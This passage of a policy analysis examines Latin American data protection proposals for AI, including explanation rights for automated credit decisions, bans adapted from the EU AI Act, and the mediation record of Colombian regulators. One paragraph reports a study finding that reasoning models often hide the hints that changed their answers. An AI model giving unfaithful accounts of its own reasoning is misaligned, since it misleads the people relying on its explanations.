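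Adding the Court would be simple in principle, but it can decide cases only against states that accept its jurisdiction, currently about 20. The United States, Canada and Cuba have never done so, and Venezuela withdrew from the American Convention in 2013. The Court also cannot try companies, so the chatbot user could at most complain that Colombia had failed to protect her, and only after exhausting the remedies available there.

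The Court can already interpret human rights treaties in advisory opinions, which carry weight but do not bind states as a judgment does. A presentation by the Network (RIPD) lists requesting such an opinion on data protection among its plans, but gives no date. Only states and certain bodies of the Organization of American States may request one, so the Network would need one of them to do so. Seeking an opinion would still be easier than ratifying a treaty, and the request could build on the 2023 judgment by covering what states must do about private databases and foreign companies.

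### Joining Convention 108+

Latin American countries could also join an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention 108. The Council has sought members in the region and promotes the convention as a binding agreement based on principles that countries can easily put into national law. Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay belong to the original 1981 version. The 2018 update, Convention 108+, needed 38 ratifications to take effect and still had too few in early 2025.

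The Inter-American drafters clearly know Convention 108+ well, since their list of rights follows it almost line by line before adding data portability and Brazil's right to review of automated decisions. Their draft lacks the convention's detailed rules on mutual assistance, including joint investigations. Membership in Convention 108+ also helps a country seeking an adequacy decision, because under the GDPR's preamble, the European Commission should take it into account.

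Convention 108+ is less useful for the chatbot case. Each party applies it to data handling within its jurisdiction, which leaves open whether a foreign company falls under it. It also has no procedure for individual complaints to an international body. A country must have suitable legislation before it can join, so Guatemala would have to pass a law first.

Convention 108+ is the more practical choice for countries that already have a general law, and they could deal with foreign companies by adopting Article 5 of the revised standards. The Inter-American draft would not prevent them from doing both, since it leaves intact other treaties that offer equal or stronger protection.

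## The AI rules he proposes for the Ibero-American standards

Remolina drafted his AI rules for the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB, in Spanish), which commissioned him to update the 2017 standards. The commission follows from SEGIB's charter of digital rights, the *Carta Iberoamericana de Principios y Derechos en los Entornos Digitales* (2023), which the region's heads of state and government adopted in Santo Domingo on 25 March 2023. Its ten headings include privacy, special attention to children, and a people-centred approach to emerging technologies. SEGIB's progress leaflet, *Así avanza la Carta Iberoamericana de Principios y Derechos* (2026), lists new data protection standards among the charter's results, along with standards on consumer protection and digital identity.

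Remolina Angarita sees three problems in AI's use of personal data: poor data, faulty algorithms and opaque decisions. All three could affect the woman in Bogotá with the false default on her credit file. The default is poor data, the algorithm is faulty if a programming error makes it count the default twice, and the decision is opaque if the bank tells her only that her score was too low. He takes much of this diagnosis from an August 2023 UN report by Ana Brian Nougrères, with whom he later wrote the Inter-American convention. The diagnosis is plausible, but he supports it with international documents rather than Latin American cases, so it doesn't show which problem is most common in the region.

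The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD) included part of his proposal in its revised standards but left out his list of prohibited AI practices. *Boletín Informativo Nº47* (2026), a newsletter from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), mentions new material in the standards on AI, automated decisions, bias, data quality, neurodata and children. The standards do not name Remolina, but their new paragraph on protecting children's data opens with the same words as his, so RIPD probably used his draft.

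Remolina would allow neurodata, which come from a person's nervous system, to be used only for health care and research. The Network instead classes several uses as high-risk and suggests that states could ban them. For children's data, Remolina proposes tighter security and restricted access, and the Network adds measures such as age checks and limits on profiling.

### Dignity, precaution and data quality

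Remolina's proposed article on human dignity would oblige states to prevent uses of personal data, and of scientific or technological advances, that harm human dignity, human rights or humanity. The duty would fall on governments, so the woman could not invoke the article directly against her bank. The Network instead made dignity a guide to interpreting the other principles. This may help her more, because a regulator could use it when deciding whether the bank had treated her fairly.

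He also proposes separate principles of prevention and precaution. Prevention requires organisations to take measures against harm. Precaution, an idea familiar from environmental law, applies when nobody knows whether harm will occur. Suppose the bank cannot predict how a new AI model would treat applicants with no credit history. If the harm could be serious and irreversible, the bank would have to drop the model or take protective measures.

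The draft does not specify how much doubt triggers this duty, who decides, or which measures are enough. A strict regulator could treat the duty as a ban on almost any new model, while a bank could claim to comply by adding a warning to its application form. An impact assessment is a procedure for dealing with the same uncertainty, and the revised standards call for one before any high-risk use of AI. RIPD adds that an organisation must consult the data protection authority if the assessment shows a high risk without suitable safeguards.

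On data quality, Remolina wants to prohibit the use of "partial, incomplete, fragmented" or misleading data. As in the Inter-American convention, he takes the wording from Article 4(d) of Colombia's 2012 law and changes only the verb that introduces the ban. The rule works well for credit files, where one missing payment record can make a reliable borrower look like a defaulter.

It works less well for AI. Developers train models on samples, which are partial by definition, and data protection law requires organisations to collect no more than they need. Read literally, the ban would cover a bank that trained its software on a tenth of its past loans, even if that tenth was representative. Remolina's own summary of the proposal would have made a better rule because it is narrower, referring to data that lead to errors in decisions about people.

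The Network asks organisations to take reasonable steps to keep data, including training and testing data, accurate and representative throughout an AI system's life. They must also check the system's predictions periodically, especially when these could seriously affect people. The Network did not adopt the Colombian sentence, which would be less useful to the woman because software can produce a wrong prediction about her even from a correct file.

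### Explaining a refused loan

Remolina's draft would help her before and after the bank's decision. When she applies, the bank would have to tell her that it uses AI, which information the system considers, in general terms how it reaches a decision, and whether a qualified person checks the result. It would also have to tell her that she can ask for an explanation. The Network adopted a similar duty that also covers the system's relevant limitations.

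If the bank refuses the loan, she could demand an explanation that is true, complete, easy to understand and specific to her case. It would have to describe precisely how the system reached its result. The bank would have to tell her that the recorded default counted against her, not just that her score was too low. She could then use habeas data to make the credit bureau correct the file. The bank would also need a responsible person who could hear her concerns and start a review.

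Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must seriously affect the applicant in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A mortgage refusal could qualify, for example if she suspects discrimination.

| | Remolina's draft | AI Act, Article 86 | Revised standards |
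|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any decision that affects the person | Decisions with serious effects, based on certain high-risk systems | Wholly or essentially automated decisions, where a contract or consent permits them |
| What she learns | The information and process behind the decision, in full | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic, main criteria and deciding factors |
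| Who must explain | The bank or a contractor that handles data for it | The bank, as user of the system | The bank |
| Human involvement | A responsible person who can start a review | Not part of this article | A qualified person who can depart from the result |

The main advantage of Remolina's right is its wide scope, which covers two cases that the revised standards could miss. Under those standards, the bank could avoid the duty to explain by having an employee genuinely reconsider the software's recommendation, because the decision would no longer be essentially automated. The duty also might not apply to an automated refusal of a welfare benefit if a national law authorised it, since RIPD requires an explanation only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

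However, he includes no exceptions. The Inter-American convention he co-wrote protects trade secrets, but his draft for the standards does not mention them. It also does not protect fraud detection, although future applicants could learn how to avoid suspicion from a bank's full explanation of why it suspected an earlier one.

A February 2025 ruling on the GDPR by the EU's Court of Justice offers a workable compromise between explaining automated decisions and protecting trade secrets. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two interests. The ruling means that European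 applicants do not have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act alone. Remolina's legal data stop at the end of 2024, so they do not cover it.

Accuracy is harder to secure than scope. In a traditional credit scorecard, each item adds or subtracts points, so the bank can tell the woman exactly how many points she lost for the default. If the bank asks a language model to assess her application and then explain its answer, the explanation may sound convincing and still be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this problem by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

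Later models may do better, but a bank could not assume so under Remolina's rule. It would need evidence beyond the model's own explanation, such as whether the result changes when the bank runs the application again without the default. His insistence on precision is therefore valuable, although he does not discuss how an organisation could achieve it or what should happen if it cannot. The Network's requirement to disclose the deciding factors raises the same difficulty.

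### Prohibited practices

Remolina takes his bans from Article 5 of the AI Act, mostly word for word. They cover:

- manipulation that causes considerable harm
- exploitation of people's age, disability or economic situation
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- crime prediction based only on profiling or personality
- untargeted scraping of face images for recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
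- biometric sorting of people by characteristics such as race, beliefs or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

The biggest change is that he would ban processing personal data for these purposes with any tool, while the AI Act bans selling or using AI systems for them. An authority that scored citizens' social behaviour by hand in a spreadsheet would break his rule but not the AI Act. But a company could sell emotion-recognition software to employers without breaking his rule, as long as it handled no personal data itself. The authorities would have to pursue each employer that used the software.

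Remolina also proposes a broader ban on manipulation than the AI Act's, which covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. He omits that limit but keeps the other conditions: the practice must substantially change people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or be likely to cause considerable harm.

If a betting app used a gambler's bank data to send truthful offers late at night on payday, a regulator applying the AI Act's clause would have to prove that the app used a manipulative technique. Remolina's clause would require proof only of the effect on the gambler and the harm. There is a good case for this broader rule, but he does not make it. The omission of the techniques may be an editing mistake, because the sentence lacks a verb where they should be, and his summary of Article 5 earlier in the report includes them.

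His clause on live biometric identification has a more serious gap. It allows the police to use it if the use "meets certain requirements" and is strictly necessary to find victims, prevent terrorist attacks or catch suspects, but his draft does not list the requirements. The AI Act does, and they include prior authorisation by a court or independent authority except in urgent cases. A parliament that copied his draft would leave out this main safeguard.

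Most of the AI Act has no counterpart in his draft. He proposes no category of high-risk systems and no duties for the makers of general-purpose models, on which chatbots run. The developer of the bank's credit-scoring software would not have to test it or keep technical records before selling it. Remolina notes that the Act has 113 articles and says he will discuss only certain aspects related to personal data.

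He also overstates the scope of one duty in that selection. He writes that high-risk systems require an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights before deployment, but Article 27 imposes this mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

He worked from the 2024 text of the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, some of them until August 2028. It also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The European Commission says this ban has applied since December 2026. Data protection law can already apply to some of this conduct, since making a fake nude of a real woman involves using her photograph.

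The Network kept the 2017 ban on discriminatory automated processing but added none of Remolina's Article 5 bans. It did add a protection he had not proposed. People can object, without giving a reason, when a company develops or runs an AI system on the basis of its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent. They could, for example, refuse to let a company use their posts to train a chatbot. However, the Network concedes that removing data from a system is not always technically possible.

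### Regulators and mediation

Remolina wants existing data protection authorities to enforce these rules and does not propose a separate AI regulator. He argues that the authorities need more independence, larger budgets, technical training, better equipment and salaries that can compete with those in the private sector. He also acknowledges that new standards will achieve little unless countries change their own laws and adopt policies suited to local needs.

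His evidence about what regulators lack comes from a 2024 European Commission report on the GDPR, which he once misattributes to the Council of Europe. Between 2020 and 2024, data protection authorities in 14 EU countries increased their staff by more than 25%, but authorities still told the Commission they had too few people and too little technical expertise. If regulators in richer countries struggle with these shortages, those in Latin America will probably find it harder to check whether a bank's explanation matches what its software did.

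The Network agrees that full autonomy is the aim, but where that is not feasible, it allows states to give the authority enough "functional" autonomy to do its job. Colombia could meet this lower standard without separating its authority from the Ministry of Commerce. The exception also gives governments an excuse to keep a regulator under their control.

Remolina recommends mediation to relieve overloaded authorities. His model is SIC Facilita, a free online service of the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio in which a person and a company negotiate in a chat that the agency manages. The agency opened it to data protection disputes in February 2019, while he headed its data protection office. He reports that people submitted 19,441 complaints between then and March 2023, of which 14,669 (75%) ended in an agreement or quick solution. His office had earlier reported an average of 20 days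 per case, compared with about six months for a formal complaint.

This is an impressive record for credit disputes. Of the requests, 83% asked for the deletion of negative credit reports. The woman with the false loan could well get her file corrected within weeks. But the comparison with formal complaints is not entirely fair, because companies choose whether to take part and the harder cases may go to the regulator. The figures also do not show whether people got everything they were entitled to.

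Mediation is less suited to AI. If the woman does not know why the software rejected her, she cannot judge whether the bank's offer is fair. Even a good settlement would help only her, while the same fault could affect thousands of other applicants. Remolina presents mediation as an addition to legal action, which lessens this problem, but an authority would still need to look for patterns in the complaints and investigate the software behind them. His draft would require authorities to promote mediation, whereas the Network merely permits it if it is voluntary and impartial and people can still go to court.

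### Harms without personal data

The strongest objection to regulating AI through data protection law is that some harms involve no personal data. A chatbot could help a criminal write malware, or faulty software could shut down a power grid, without using information about any identifiable person. The standards would cover neither case, while the AI Act has rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for AI safety components in critical infrastructure.

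Remolina does not answer this objection directly. His article on dignity mentions technological advances that harm society or humanity, but it only tells states to act. His precautionary principle also mentions harm to society but applies only to personal data processing. He could fairly reply that SEGIB asked him to update data protection standards, not to write a general law on AI. In that case, countries that adopt his proposals would still need such a law.

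Peru already has one, Law 31814 of July 2023. It was short and mainly promoted AI, but a September 2025 decree prohibited some uses and set stricter duties for high-risk ones, as the AI Act does. A digital government office under the prime minister leads the law's implementation, rather than the data protection authority.

Chile's government introduced a bill in May 2024 that follows the AI Act more closely. It sorts AI systems into four groups, from unacceptable risk to no evident risk. The lower house approved it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The bill as introduced gives enforcement to the country's new data protection authority, which fits Remolina's preference for using existing regulators. But Chile's data protection law has been delayed, so an AI law that took effect before October 2027 would have no regulator to enforce it.

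According to *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026), the law firm Marval's note on the May meeting, a regional observatory is also working with the Network and SEGIB on a framework for the design, use and ethical oversight of AI systems. The framework could cover software that handles no personal data, which Remolina's draft and the revised standards cannot.
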